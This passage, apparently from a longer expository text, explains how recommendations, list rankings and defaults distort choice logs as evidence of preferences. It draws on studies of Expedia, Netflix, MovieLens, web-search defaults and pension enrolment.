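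*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) uses an early simulation to show this happening across a whole community. The 100 simulated users had fixed tastes, and each chose one new item at every step. A user weighed how much she expected to like an item against its place in her list. Place counted so heavily that an item in tenth place had to be more than six times as appealing as the top one to be chosen.

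Chaney and colleagues measured how much similar users' choices overlapped, and compared this with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes. When they trained a system only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then returned to it. When they retrained it at every step on all the choices so far, the overlap kept growing, without a matching gain in how much users liked what they chose. This happened with every system except one that recommended at random. The users who benefited least from a system generally had the most overlap beyond the ideal.

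The users' tastes did not change during the simulation, so the recommender caused the excess. An analyst who saw only the log might well have concluded that the users were coming to like the same things.

*T-RECS* (2021), which introduced software for simulations of this kind, reconstructs the earlier simulation from its published description, with 400 trials per recommender instead of ten. Retraining again produced much more overlap, though the figures didn't match exactly, so the result doesn't depend on one team's code. But both simulations assume fixed tastes and the same strong influence of the list on users' choices, and only experiments with real users can test whether people behave like that.

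### Inferring the constraint instead

In the peanut example, the robot assumed which options the shopper had and inferred her taste. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead take the reward as known and infer what the person was unable to do. If the robot knew that the shopper was thrifty, her purchase would have a probability of 0.12 with both packets within reach and 1 with only the flashy one. The purchase would therefore be about eight times as likely if something had kept her from the plain packet.

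Ruling out an option removes its term from the sum in the softmax formula, which raises the predicted probability of whatever the person did. The best fit would therefore come from ruling out everything the person didn't do. To prevent this, Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time and stop when the next one improves the fit too little.

A test of the method had 16 volunteers walk around an obstacle on the floor. The method first inferred from walks across the empty space that people prefer short routes, then used their detours to locate the obstacle. It also marked three clear patches of floor as blocked. Shopping logs seldom contain an equivalent of the walks across the empty space, because customers rarely choose without any limits.

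Without such a baseline, constraints and tastes are hard to tell apart. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that different combinations of the two can account for the same behaviour, which is why these methods generally assume that the reward is known. In an example adapted from theirs, a lorry driver always takes a detour worth 9 to her instead of a route over a bridge that would normally be worth 10. Her lorry may be too heavy for the bridge, or she may dislike bridges enough to take 1.5 off the value of that route. Both explanations fit every trip so far. If roadworks then cut the value of the detour to 8, a driver who dislikes bridges will cross, because 8.5 is more than 8, but one whose lorry is too heavy won't.

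Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to infer preferences and constraints together by assuming that people with different tastes face the same constraints. Some of their simulated walkers liked grass and others liked rocks, but none could cross water. If both kinds of walker avoid a square that would have suited them, it is probably forbidden. Across 50 simulated sets of walks, the method found about 96 percent of the forbidden squares on average, but about 13 percent of the squares it marked as forbidden were open squares that nobody had visited. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, reduce such mistakes by using demonstrations of several tasks. A cook who never opens a certain cupboard while making a sandwich may open it while clearing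 the table, which shows that she is allowed to open it.

It is reasonable to assume that stock limits all customers alike. If customers with quite different tastes all stop buying brand B in the same week, the shop has probably run out. Budgets and attention differ between customers, so other people's purchases reveal much less about what a particular customer could afford or what she noticed.

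## Experiments on rankings and recommendations

Chaney and colleagues' simulated users mostly chose items near the top of their lists, and people on real websites seem to do the same. But the items at the top of a website's list are usually the ones people are predicted to like, and people would click on those more than the rest whatever the order.

Randomizing the order of a list separates the effect of an item's position from people's preference for it. Suppose a travel site always lists the Harbour Hotel first and the Station Hotel tenth, and for every 1,000 visitors the Harbour gets 100 clicks and the Station 40. The site then randomly chooses for each visitor which of the two goes first and which goes tenth, so the order no longer depends on the hotels or the visitor. The Harbour now gets 100 clicks per 1,000 visitors when it is first and 50 when it is tenth, and the Station gets 80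 and 40. Moving from tenth to first therefore doubles each hotel's clicks. In the same position, the Harbour gets 1.25 times as many clicks as the Station, compared with 2.5 times as many in the original log.

### Hotels in random order

Expedia ran an experiment of this kind on its hotel searches between November 2012 and June 2013. For about a third of the searches in the data it released, it listed the hotels in random order. For the rest, it used its normal ranking, which an algorithm produced from data including earlier clicks and bookings. Ursu analysed 166,036 of these searches, with an average of 27 hotels on the page, in *The Power of Rankings* (2016) and published a revised version of the paper in 2018.

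She first checked that the order was random. In the random lists, hotels at the top and bottom had similar star ratings, review scores and prices, whereas Expedia's normal ranking put hotels with more stars, better reviews and better locations near the top. The travellers who saw random lists were also very similar to those who saw the normal ranking.

In the random lists, hotels in the first five places were about 6 percentage points more likely to get a click than those below twentieth place, after adjusting for price, star rating and other features. That difference is large, because the average hotel got a click only about 4 percent of the times it appeared.

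Once someone had clicked on a hotel, its position made no detectable difference to whether they booked it. About 7 percent of clicks in the random lists led to a booking, and Ursu found that this rate differed by only a hundredth of a percentage point between the first five places and those below the twentieth. (The margin of error was about half a point either way, so a small effect is still possible.)

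Hotels near the top still got more bookings, because more people opened their pages. Suppose 100 people open a hotel's page when it is near the top and 25 when it is near the bottom. If 8 percent of those who open the page book in each case, the log will show eight bookings for the hotel when it is near the top and two when it is near the bottom.

Ursu found that, under Expedia's normal ranking, people who clicked on the first hotel were 8 percentage points more likely to book it than people who clicked on the last, after allowing for the hotels' recorded features. The random lists suggest that this was because Expedia's algorithm had put hotels near the top that suited those travellers in ways the recorded features missed. An analyst with only the normal log might conclude that the high position itself made people who clicked more likely to book.

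Expedia released only searches with at least one click, so the data omit people who looked at a random list and gave up. The data also include far more bookings than a normal sample would, especially from Expedia's own ranking, so researchers can't use them to estimate how much random ordering reduced bookings. Expedia randomized the hotels' positions but couldn't randomize who clicked on them. Someone who opens the page of the twenty-fifth hotel has chosen to scroll that far and may be keener to book, which could hide some harm from a low position.

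Ursu also estimated the dollar value of position, using a model in which shoppers open hotel pages one at a time until another look isn't worth the effort. The 2018 version of *The Power of Rankings* reports an average position effect of $1.92, for hotels that cost about $160 a night, down from $2.64 in the 2016 version. Earlier researchers, who had no randomly ordered lists, had reported effects as high as $35.

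The average effect of position can be a poor guide to a particular hotel, however. Greminger (2021), in *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings*, used the same random lists to show that a low position reduces clicks more for attractive hotels. Each step down the list lowered the chance of a click by about 0.08 percentage points for a hotel with fairly unattractive features, and by more than three times as much for one with very attractive features. The drop was also larger for cheap hotels than for expensive ones.

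Greminger's explanation is that people stop scrolling. If half the shoppers never reach a given position in the list, a hotel there that 10 percent of them would have opened loses 5 percentage points, while one that 2 percent would have opened loses 1. An analyst who corrected the log by adding the same number of clicks to every hotel in that position would therefore add too many for the less popular hotel and too few for the more popular one.

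### Effort and trust in the ranking

People may click on the top of a list because it saves effort, or because they expect the best items to be there. Ursu argued that effort was the cause on Expedia. Her evidence came from advertisements for discounted, unnamed hotels, which Expedia placed at fixed points in most lists. An advertisement in fifth place pushes the fifth-ranked hotel down to sixth place without changing its rank among the hotels. Shoppers clicked on a hotel less often when an advertisement had pushed it down. This is good evidence for effort if shoppers judge a hotel by its rank among the other hotels, but weaker evidence if they think that anything further down the page is worse.

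*Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings* (Fong, Natan and Pantle, 2024) reports a laboratory task designed to separate effort from trust. Each of 961 participants made ten choices, each from a list of ten new products. Each product was worth points, which the experimenters later converted into money. Participants could see part of a product's value, about 20 points on average, but had to pay one point to uncover the rest, about 40 points on average. Everyone valued points in the same way, so differences in taste couldn't affect the results.

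One group saw the products in random order and knew the order was random. Another saw them in random order without being told. A third group, also not told how the products were ordered, saw lists in which the products with the highest hidden values were usually near the top.

Participants in all three groups were more likely to click on products near the top of the list. In the two groups with random lists, moving a product down one place reduced its chance of a click by as much as taking 0.3 points off its visible value. The participants who knew that the order was random had no reason to expect better products at the top, so this effect must come mostly from effort or the habit of reading downwards. In the group with sorted lists, moving down one place had the same effect as losing 0.55 points. The difference between the sorted and random groups was absent in the first round, which suggests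 that participants with sorted lists learned from experience to trust the ranking.

In a second experiment, Fong and colleagues switched from sorted to random lists without telling participants, who kept strongly favouring the top of the list for several rounds. Shoppers on a real site may do the same if the site randomizes its lists for a few weeks without telling them. The random lists would still give a correct estimate of how much position affects clicks, but a researcher could attribute the effect to the effort of looking further down the list when some of it comes from shoppers' leftover trust in the earlier sorting.

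The distinction affects predictions about what happens if a site starts to put its worst products first. Shoppers can learn to distrust the ranking, but scrolling will be as tiresome as before. Fong and colleagues estimated that such a change would reduce the benefit shoppers get from buying by 0.84 percent. A model that ignored shoppers' beliefs about the ranking gave an estimate of 3.3 percent.

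It isn't clear how much people trust the order of results in real hotel searches. Participants given randomly ordered lists behaved alike whether or not they knew the order was random, so they don't seem to have assumed beforehand that options near the top were better. But a list of point values looks little like a travel site, and participants may not have connected the two.

### Recommendations on Netflix

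Netflix's home page selects and orders titles for each user, so people mostly see recommendations for titles they are already likely to watch. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of a recommendation from the appeal of the title itself. They used 35 days of viewing data from early 2025 for about 2 million users in the United States, choosing from about 7,000 titles.

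In their model, the utility of title j for user i on day t is

u = Aᵢₜ · Bⱼ + βⱼ + ε.

Aᵢₜ is a list of numbers that describes the user's tastes, estimated from what she has watched before. Bⱼ is a similar list for the title, and the product of the two lists measures how well the title matches her tastes. βⱼ is a bonus added only if Netflix recommends the title to her that day, and its size depends on whether the title appears in the large panel at the top, among the first 25 recommendations or among the first 100. The last term, ε, is random variation. The softmax formula from the peanut example turns these utilities into the chance that she watches each title. Watching nothing on Netflix that day is also an option, with its utility set at zero.

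To estimate the bonus, the model has to compare users who were otherwise equally likely to watch a title, only some of whom saw it recommended. Zielnicki and colleagues assume that, among users with the same recorded characteristics and viewing history, chance determines who gets the recommendation. Economists call such exposure "conditionally exogenous", and statisticians call the condition ignorability. The assumption is more plausible here than in most logs, because Netflix's algorithm uses only recorded data and deliberately includes some random recommendations to learn from. But if the model's summary of a user's tastes is cruder than the algorithm's, the estimated bonus will include some of the effect of tastes that the model missed.

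Netflix checked the model with an experiment. It randomly divided users into eight groups of about a million each and, for five weeks, showed each group more of one category, such as series or films in a certain language, and less of the others. The researchers then looked at what viewers watched instead. If a group of titles loses 100 viewers because Netflix recommends it less, and 30 of them watch another specific title instead, the "diversion ratio" to that title is 0.3.

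The model's predicted diversion ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with those in the experiment. Estimating the model from randomized data produced similar bonuses, which is a fairly direct check on the assumption about chance.

### Selection, targeting and exposure

Zielnicki and colleagues then asked why a user who gets a recommendation is so much more likely to watch the title than an average user who doesn't. They divided the difference into three parts:

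- **Selection** (51.3 percent): the users Netflix picks would have been more likely to watch the title anyway.
- **Targeting** (41.9 percent): a recommendation raises their chance of watching by more than it would raise an average user's.
- **Exposure** (6.8 percent): a recommendation raises even an average user's chance of watching.

Exposure seems tiny, yet it roughly triples an average user's chance of watching. That chance is so low to begin with that tripling it adds little. Suppose an average user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of watching a certain title on a given day. The percentages then imply roughly the following chances per 1,000 users:

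| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Average user | 1 | 3 |
| User Netflix picks | 16 | 30 |

In the log, 30 in 1,000 of the picked users watched the title, against 1 in 1,000 of users in general. Selection accounts for 15 of the 29 extra viewers per 1,000, and those people would have watched the title without the recommendation. Another 2 come from exposure, which has nothing to do with the picked users' tastes, so a naive reader of the log would be wrong to put the whole gap down to taste.

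The remaining 12 come from targeting and are harder to classify. These viewers probably like the title, since the same recommendation would have had much less effect on other people. But they wouldn't have watched it that day if Netflix hadn't recommended it, so an analyst who wants to know what they would watch on a different service shouldn't count them the same way as the 15.

Netflix's recommendations may partly explain even the 15, because the model estimates a user's tastes from what she has watched, and Netflix recommended much of that too.

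The split between targeting and exposure also depends on the model's formula. The bonus for any one title is the same for every user, so the model doesn't directly measure whether some people respond more to recommendations than others. Targeted users respond more in the model because of how the formula turns utility into a probability. A bonus that triples the odds raises a 1 percent chance to about 3 percent and a 10 percent chance to 25 percent. The experiment with eight groups supports the model's predictions about which titles people switch to, but it doesn't test this split separately.

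The proportions depend on the recommender. When Zielnicki and colleagues simulated an older algorithm, of the kind Netflix used around 2015, the three parts were about equal. When they simulated random recommendations, nearly all of the difference came from exposure. A correction based on one system's log therefore can't be assumed to work for another system, or even for the same system a few years later.

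They also used the model to estimate how often people would watch anything at all. It predicted 4 percent less viewing with the older algorithm, 12 percent less if everyone was recommended the most popular titles, and 16 percent less with random recommendations. Total viewing would be much more concentrated on a few titles under the older algorithm or the most popular titles, but only slightly less concentrated under random recommendations.

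This is compatible with the simulations in which recommenders made users more alike. Chaney and colleagues measured how much similar users' choices overlapped, and two similar users can watch more of the same things while viewing as a whole spreads over more titles. The researchers also repeatedly retrained their recommenders on the resulting choices, which the Netflix comparison didn't do.

### When the algorithm improves

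A larger Netflix experiment tested changes to the algorithm itself. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, report on 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. Netflix kept one group on the old version of its recommender and gave the other each improvement as it came out. Netflix assigned subscribers at random, so the two groups had the same tastes on average, and any lasting difference between their logs came from the recommender.

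The group with the improvements watched more and relied more on recommendations. Their viewing shifted from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, while viewing of the most obscure titles changed little. This fits the earlier model, in which moderately popular titles gained most from targeting.

Aridor, Chou and colleagues explain the shift by how much data each title generates. When a recommender has little data on who would like a title, it tends to recommend something popular instead. A better algorithm needs less data, so it can identify likely viewers of a moderately popular drama, though perhaps not of a film that hardly anyone has seen. If they are right, some titles look unpopular in old logs because the old algorithm had too little data to match them with viewers. The experiment can't confirm this explanation on its own because it tested many changes at once.

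### Recommendations that change what people expect

The Netflix model uses a single bonus for all of a recommendation's effects. A recommendation may make someone aware of a title, and it may also give her reason to think she would probably enjoy it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated these two effects on MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films but doesn't show them.

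For each of more than 1,000 users, they took the 750 films the site would have been most likely to recommend and divided them at random into three groups with similar predicted ratings. The site could recommend films from the first group. It never recommended films from the second, but asked the user in surveys how good she expected some of them to be, which brought them to her attention without suggesting she would like them. It neither recommended films from the third group nor asked about them.

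Over six months, users watched about 1.2 percent of the films that the site neither recommended nor drew attention to. Drawing attention to a film raised this rate by 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it raised the rate by 1.8 points, so most of the effect of a recommendation came from something other than attention.

The surveys suggest that when users were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. A recommendation also raised the chance that they opened the film's details page from 1.2 to 5.7 percent, while a survey question had no such effect. In a later version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) report that the information in recommendations mattered most to less experienced users.

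The comparison probably understates the effect of attention, because a survey question is easier to forget than a film that keeps appearing on the home page. Because viewing time is limited, a user who watches a recommended film may also skip one of the others, which would make the effect of recommendations look larger than it is.

If recommendations inform people, some of the choices they prompt may reflect preferences better than the choices already in the log. A user who would love a film but expects to hate it won't watch it, so her log will misrepresent her taste until something changes her mind. A recommendation can correct this only if the site is right that she would like the film. A wrong prediction can also lead her to watch a film, and the log will record that viewing in the same way.

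A displayed prediction can influence a person's rating of a film even after she has seen it. In 2003, Cosley and colleagues asked MovieLens users to rate films they had already rated, while showing them predictions that were sometimes deliberately too high or too low. The new ratings moved towards the predictions. In 2013, Adomavicius and colleagues reported similar results from laboratory experiments in which people watched television programmes or read jokes. The effect depended on how reliable participants thought the system was.

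A recommender that learns from ratings influenced by its own predictions will seem more accurate than it is. If it shows a user a prediction of four stars for a film she would otherwise have given three, and she gives it three and a half, the recorded rating is half a star too high and the prediction appears to be off by half a star instead of a full star.

On Expedia, by contrast, a hotel's position had no visible effect once someone had opened its page. One likely reason is that the page gave travellers photographs, reviews and other details to judge the hotel by. Someone rating a film, however, can see the predicted rating while she tries to put a number on how much she enjoyed it, and she may have no better guide.

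### What would have happened anyway

Sharma, Hofman and Watts estimated in 2015 that at least three-quarters of the clicks on Amazon's recommendations would probably have happened without them. For example, someone looking at a tent may click on a sleeping bag that Amazon recommends when she would have searched for one anyway.

They had no experiment, so they looked for products that suddenly drew many more visitors while demand for the products recommended beside them stayed the same. Suppose a television programme mentions a novel and 10,000 extra people look at its page. If 200 of them click through to a cookbook that Amazon recommends there, and no more people than usual look for the cookbook by other routes, the recommendation probably caused those 200 clicks. The method works only if the programme did not itself increase demand for the cookbook. It also covers only products with sudden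 surges, whose visitors may not be typical.

As a rough comparison, MovieLens users watched 3 percent of the films the site could recommend and 1.2 percent of those it could not, so about 40 percent of the viewing in the recommended group would have happened anyway. The Netflix figures imply a share of a little over half, or 16 of the 30 viewers in the table.

All three studies suggest that simply counting what people choose after a recommendation overstates its effect, but their estimates of how much differ. They also measured different things. Clicking on an Amazon product takes a moment, while watching a film takes two hours. On MovieLens, people had six months to find a film by themselves, whereas the Netflix model estimates only whether they would have watched it that day.

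Another apparent conflict comes mostly from different definitions of exposure. Exposure triples an average user's chance of watching on Netflix but raises it by only a sixth on MovieLens. Zielnicki and colleagues count everything a recommendation does for an average Netflix user as exposure, including the information it gives, while the MovieLens definition covers only attention. When its full effect is counted, a recommendation on MovieLens raises the chance from 1.2 to 3 percent, which is quite close to the tripling on Netflix.

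Netflix gets about 80 percent of its viewing hours from recommendations, according to Aridor, Chou and colleagues, but their model predicts that people would watch only 16 percent less often if the recommendations were random. Evidently, most people who sit down to watch something will find something. They may well find different titles, though, so the recommender could greatly affect which titles appear in a person's log but only modestly affect how many. The 16 percent may be too low, because people would probably stop paying attention to random recommendations eventually.

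Outsiders can check some of these results more easily than others. Expedia chose which searches to release, but anyone can download them. Greminger used the same data as Ursu, without the company's help. Some of the MovieLens researchers belong to the laboratory that runs the site, which has no products to sell, and the team registered its main analyses in advance. Sharma and colleagues used people's browsing records, so they didn't depend on Amazon for data.

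Both Netflix studies rely on private data and on researchers whom Netflix employed or paid, several of whom held a financial stake in the company. This doesn't justify dismissing the studies, since only Netflix could have run an experiment on 8.5 million of its subscribers. But Netflix has an interest in the finding that its recommender works mainly by good targeting, and no outside team has been able to fit a different model to the same viewing records.

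## Defaults: experiments and policy changes

A default takes effect when someone does nothing, unlike a Netflix recommendation, which has no effect until someone presses play. A default therefore adds an entry to the log even when the person made no choice.

Chrome, for example, sends searches typed in its address bar to Google unless people change a setting. Suppose a log shows that a woman has searched with Google on Chrome for years. She may prefer Google. She may prefer Microsoft's Bing but find it too much trouble to change the setting, or never think about the setting at all. Or she may never have used Bing and wrongly expect it to be worse. Her log is the same in every case, so a researcher can only tell these cases apart by changing something and watching what she does next.

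| Why she uses Google | If she has to choose | If she has to choose after two weeks on Bing | If someone moves her to Bing and leaves her alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers it, and would change the setting to get it | Google | Google | Google |
| Prefers it, but never thinks about the setting | Google | Google | Bing |
| Prefers Bing, but hasn't got round to switching | Bing | Bing | Bing |
| Would prefer Bing, but expects it to be worse | Google | Bing | Bing |

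### Google users try Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tried all three changes. In spring 2024 they recruited 2,354 desktop users in the United States, who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The results cover the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months, 96 percent of whom used Google. The *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2024) fixed the groups and the main comparisons in advance.

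One group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and then followed instructions for setting it. Only 1.2 percent of the Google users picked Bing, or about two people out of 149. Effort and forgetfulness can't explain why the rest stayed with Google, because they had to make a choice and were guided through the steps. Among Bing users, 14 percent picked Google, though there were only 32 of them in the group.

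The researchers offered another group $10 to do at least 90 percent of their searches on Bing for two weeks, and 58 percent of the Google users switched. When the payments stopped, these people had to choose a default again, and 33 percent of them kept Bing. Without this group, the study would have looked like good evidence that almost everyone who uses Google prefers it.

People who accept $10 to leave Google are probably less attached to it than most, so it is fairer to compare whole groups, including those who turned the money down. In the last week of the study, Bing's share of searches was 22 percent among Google users offered money for the two-week trial and 2.5 percent among those who only had to choose a search engine. Users were assigned to the groups at random, so the difference must come from the offer and the two weeks on Bing that followed.

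Using Bing improved people's opinion of it. On a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better), the average rating among Google users who took the $10 rose from −1.4 to −0.9. For some users, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on every page. These users rated the relevance of Bing's links slightly lower afterward than they had at the start. Google users had evidently expected Bing's results to be only slightly more relevant than they are in reverse order.

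In a survey at the end, 66 percent of those who had actively chosen to keep Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had got used to it. The second answer makes preferences harder to measure, because if two weeks on Bing made people like it more, years on Google may have done the same for Google. The default would then have helped to create the preference. Allcott and colleagues predicted almost the same market shares whether people had found Bing better than expected or had got used to it, but their data can't fully separate the two explanations.

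Larger payments raised Bing's share of searches during the two weeks, from 31 percent among those offered $1 to 64 percent at $10 and 74 percent at $25. Many Google users therefore hardly minded which search engine they used, while others wouldn't leave Google for $25, although both groups' logs were nearly all Google before the experiment.

### Moving the default and leaving people alone

A third group could earn $10 by switching to Bing for two days, after which the researchers gave them no further instructions. Of the Google users in this group, 81 percent accepted. A week later, those who had accepted were still doing 66 percent of their searches on Bing. The figure had dropped to 60 percent by the end of the second week and to 46 percent by the end of the second month.

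Of every 100 people who took the money, about 46 were still using Bing two months later. When the researchers asked people who had stayed why, 38 percent said they preferred Bing and 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort. If those answers are typical, about 17 of every 100 who took the money stayed because they preferred Bing, and about 19 because they forgot to switch back or found it too much effort.

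Allcott and colleagues used all these results to estimate a model in which the share of people who leave the default is

(1 − φ) × S(perceived advantage of the alternative − cost of switching).

Here φ is the share of people who never pay attention to the setting, and S is the share of the rest who think the alternative is worth the switch. The estimate of φ was 34 percent, with a margin of error from 20 to 41 percent. The estimated cost of switching was under a cent per fortnight.

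The model implies that 987 of 1,000 Chrome users would use Google if it were the default, but only 542 would if Bing were the default. If they all paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good both search engines were, 820 would use Google. Their tastes are the same in all three cases, so a log collected under either default misstates how many of them prefer Google.

Most people do prefer Google, then, though by less than their logs suggest. Across all desktop users, including those on Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, removing every friction would raise Bing's share from 11 to 24 percent. (The 2025 version of *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* put the gain at 15 percentage points instead of 13.)

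In the model, making everyone choose a search engine would raise Google's share by 0.2 percentage points, because a few Chrome users would move to Bing and slightly more Edge users would move to Google. Correcting people's beliefs about quality while keeping the current defaults would lower it by 9 points. An active choice shows what someone wants given what she believes about the options, and these users had formed their beliefs about Bing without using it. Both search engines were free, available and named in the question, so even a log of the full choice set and everything the user noticed would not have shown that those beliefs were mistaken.

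Changing the default to Bing everywhere would cut Google's share to about half, but users would lose the equivalent of $73 a year on average, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never switch back. The most promising policy in the model makes Bing the default for two weeks and then requires users to choose. Google's share would fall by 15 percentage points, and users would be no worse off on average.

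These figures come from people who take paid online surveys and who were younger and better educated than American adults overall. They may respond to $10 more readily than most people. The experiment also didn't cover phones, where changing the default may be harder. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google.

### Pensions people didn't sign up for

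An employer can change a default for thousands of people at once, which gives researchers something close to an experiment. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that offered a 401(k), a pension account into which employees pay part of their salary. Until April 1998, employees had to sign up. From then on, the company automatically enrolled new employees and put 3 percent of their pay into a low-risk fund unless they opted out or chose something else.

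Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it, when both groups had worked there for 3 to 15 months. Participation was 37 percent in the earlier group and 86 percent in the later one. The company had also started letting employees join sooner, but a separate comparison suggested this made little difference.

An analyst who took participation as a sign of wanting to save would have drawn quite different conclusions from the two groups. In the earlier group, participation rose from 13 percent in the lowest pay band to 68 percent in the highest, so low earners would seem to have little interest in a pension. In the later group, participation ranged only from 80 to 95 percent across pay bands.

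The amounts people saved are even harder to interpret. Of every 100 employees in the later group, 65 contributed exactly 3 percent of pay. Judging by the earlier group, only about 4 of those 65 would have chosen 3 percent, and at most 49 would not have joined. That leaves at least 12 who would have joined at another rate, and most earlier participants had picked 6 percent or more. The 3 percent records therefore include people who would have saved nothing, people who would have saved more, and a few who wanted 3 percent. With non-participants counted as zero, average contributions rose only from about 2.7 to 3.8 percent of pay, much less than the jump in participation suggests.

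The published version, *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), attributes this behaviour partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice. An employee who stays at 3 percent because she thinks her employer recommends it has made a decision, but the log doesn't record the belief it depends on.

### Whether the effect lasts

People who have to sign up for a pension often do so eventually. In Madrian and Shea's earlier group, participation rose from 37 to 49 percent over the following year. In NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, participation among workers without automatic enrolment rose from about 25 percent after one month to about 80 percent after 20 months. A worker who has not joined by her third month may therefore have put off signing up rather than decided against it.

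*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before, and estimated that automatic enrolment raises saving by only 0.6 percent of income in the long run. One reason is that employees who are not automatically enrolled catch up. Another is that people change jobs, often before they are entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions. When they leave, 42 percent of the money in their accounts is paid out in cash.

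This small effect on savings doesn't mean that employees soon correct an unwanted default. Some withdraw the money only because they have left their employer, and employers can close very small accounts without asking. But Choi and colleagues also found that most employees refused one default, automatic increases. In 21 plans with this default, only 43 percent accepted the first increase and 29 percent the third. In plans run by the investment company Vanguard, about 60 percent accepted. Choi and colleagues suggest that employees in their sample may have been more aware of when the increase was due.

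A default can thus have a very large effect when a company enrolls people in a pension and a much smaller one when it tries to raise their contributions a year later. An analyst can't use the effect size from one setting to correct a log of choices from another.

### Health plans that became a bad deal

Economists can rarely show that a person who kept a default would have been better off without it, because she might have had a reason they don't know about. A 2013 study by Benjamin Handel examined a case in which at least the financial reasons were clear. A large employer had replaced most of its health insurance plans and required all its employees to choose a plan that year. In later years, anyone who did nothing stayed in the same plan, although the premiums had changed. LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014) explains that Handel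 could compare what employees chose in the first year, without a default, with what they did once they had one.

For 559 employees, a plan with a higher deductible would have saved money whatever their medical bills turned out to be. Only 11 percent of them switched (Econlib, 2014). Worry about medical bills would not justify the choice of the 500 or so who stayed, because the plan they kept would have cost them more even in a year of serious illness. An analyst with only the later records might nevertheless conclude that they were so worried about bills that they would pay a great deal for a low deductible.

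*Sources of Consumer Inertia in the Individual Health Insurance Market* names a taste for continuity, along with inattention, as a possible reason people stay with their insurer. A patient who stays to keep her doctor has a real preference, and an analyst who treats every renewal as inertia will miss it.

The year in which everyone had to choose is better evidence, but most of the plans were new, so employees were choosing between plans they had never used. The question about search engines has the same weakness.

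Handel's model also suggests that better choices by individuals could leave employees as a group worse off. If people switched plans more readily, sicker employees would gather in the low-deductible plan, and its premium would rise. Healthy employees who wanted the extra protection would then find it too expensive.

### Learning from people who ignore the default

Most firms can't pay their customers to try the alternative, but many have changed a default at some point. *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) shows what such a change can reveal about preferences, even if each person appears in the log only once.

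Suppose 90 percent of a shop's customers get gift wrapping when it is the default, and 40 percent get it when it isn't. We can infer that the 40 percent who ask for wrapping want it and the 10 percent who decline it don't, because both groups go against the default. Together they make up the 50 percent of customers who choose the same thing whatever the default, whom Goldin and Reck call consistent. Of these, 40 out of 50, or 80 percent, prefer wrapping.

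In general, let d be the share who choose an option when it is the default, and n the share who choose it when it isn't. The share of consistent people who prefer it is

n / (n + 1 − d) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

The other half of the customers take whatever the default is. When wrapping is the default, 90 of every 100 customers get it, but only 40 of those 90 would have asked for it. An order that goes against the default is therefore good evidence of what the customer wants, but the shop can learn little from one that follows it.

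An earlier version, *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018), sets out the assumptions:

- The default doesn't change what people prefer. This could fail if customers take the default as advice.
- People who face one default are like those who face the other. If the shop makes wrapping the default only in December, the comparison is useless.
- People who would choose the same option under both defaults really prefer it. An employee who turns down a pension either way, because she gives too little weight to the future, would break this assumption.
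- Nobody does the opposite of the default, wanting wrapping only when the shop doesn't offer it automatically.

If some people behave in this contrary way, the formula counts half of them as wanting the option and half as not wanting it. This pulls the estimate towards 50 percent, so in the wrapping example at least 80 percent of the consistent customers would prefer the option.

Goldin and Reck applied the method to a somewhat different sample of employees from Madrian and Shea's company. Participation was 49.1 percent when employees had to sign up and 85.9 percent when they had to opt out. These rates imply that 63.2 percent of employees are consistent, and that 77.7 percent of those consistent employees prefer to be in the pension. With Madrian and Shea's figures of 37 and 86 percent, the formula gives 73 percent, so the answer depends somewhat on how much time employees have had to sign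 up.

They doubt that employees took the default as advice, which would have violated the first assumption. When the company made 3 percent the default for new employees, those hired earlier didn't move their contributions to that rate. They might have done so if they had seen it as a recommendation.

### Everyone else

The method gives no direct information about what people who follow the default prefer. In the wrapping example, all or none of them might prefer wrapping, so the share of all customers who prefer it could be from 40 to 90 percent. If some customers may also do the opposite of the default, the range widens to between 30 and 100 percent.

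To get a single number, an analyst has to assume how the two groups' preferences are related. In the pension data, the kinds of employee who were more often consistent were also keener on the pension, which suggests that those who followed the default were less keen. When Goldin and Reck assumed that employees of the same age, sex, race and pay were equally likely to want the pension whether or not they were consistent, they estimated that 71 percent of those who followed the default preferred to be enrolled. When they assumed instead that people go against a default only if they care enough about the outcome, the estimate was 56 percent.

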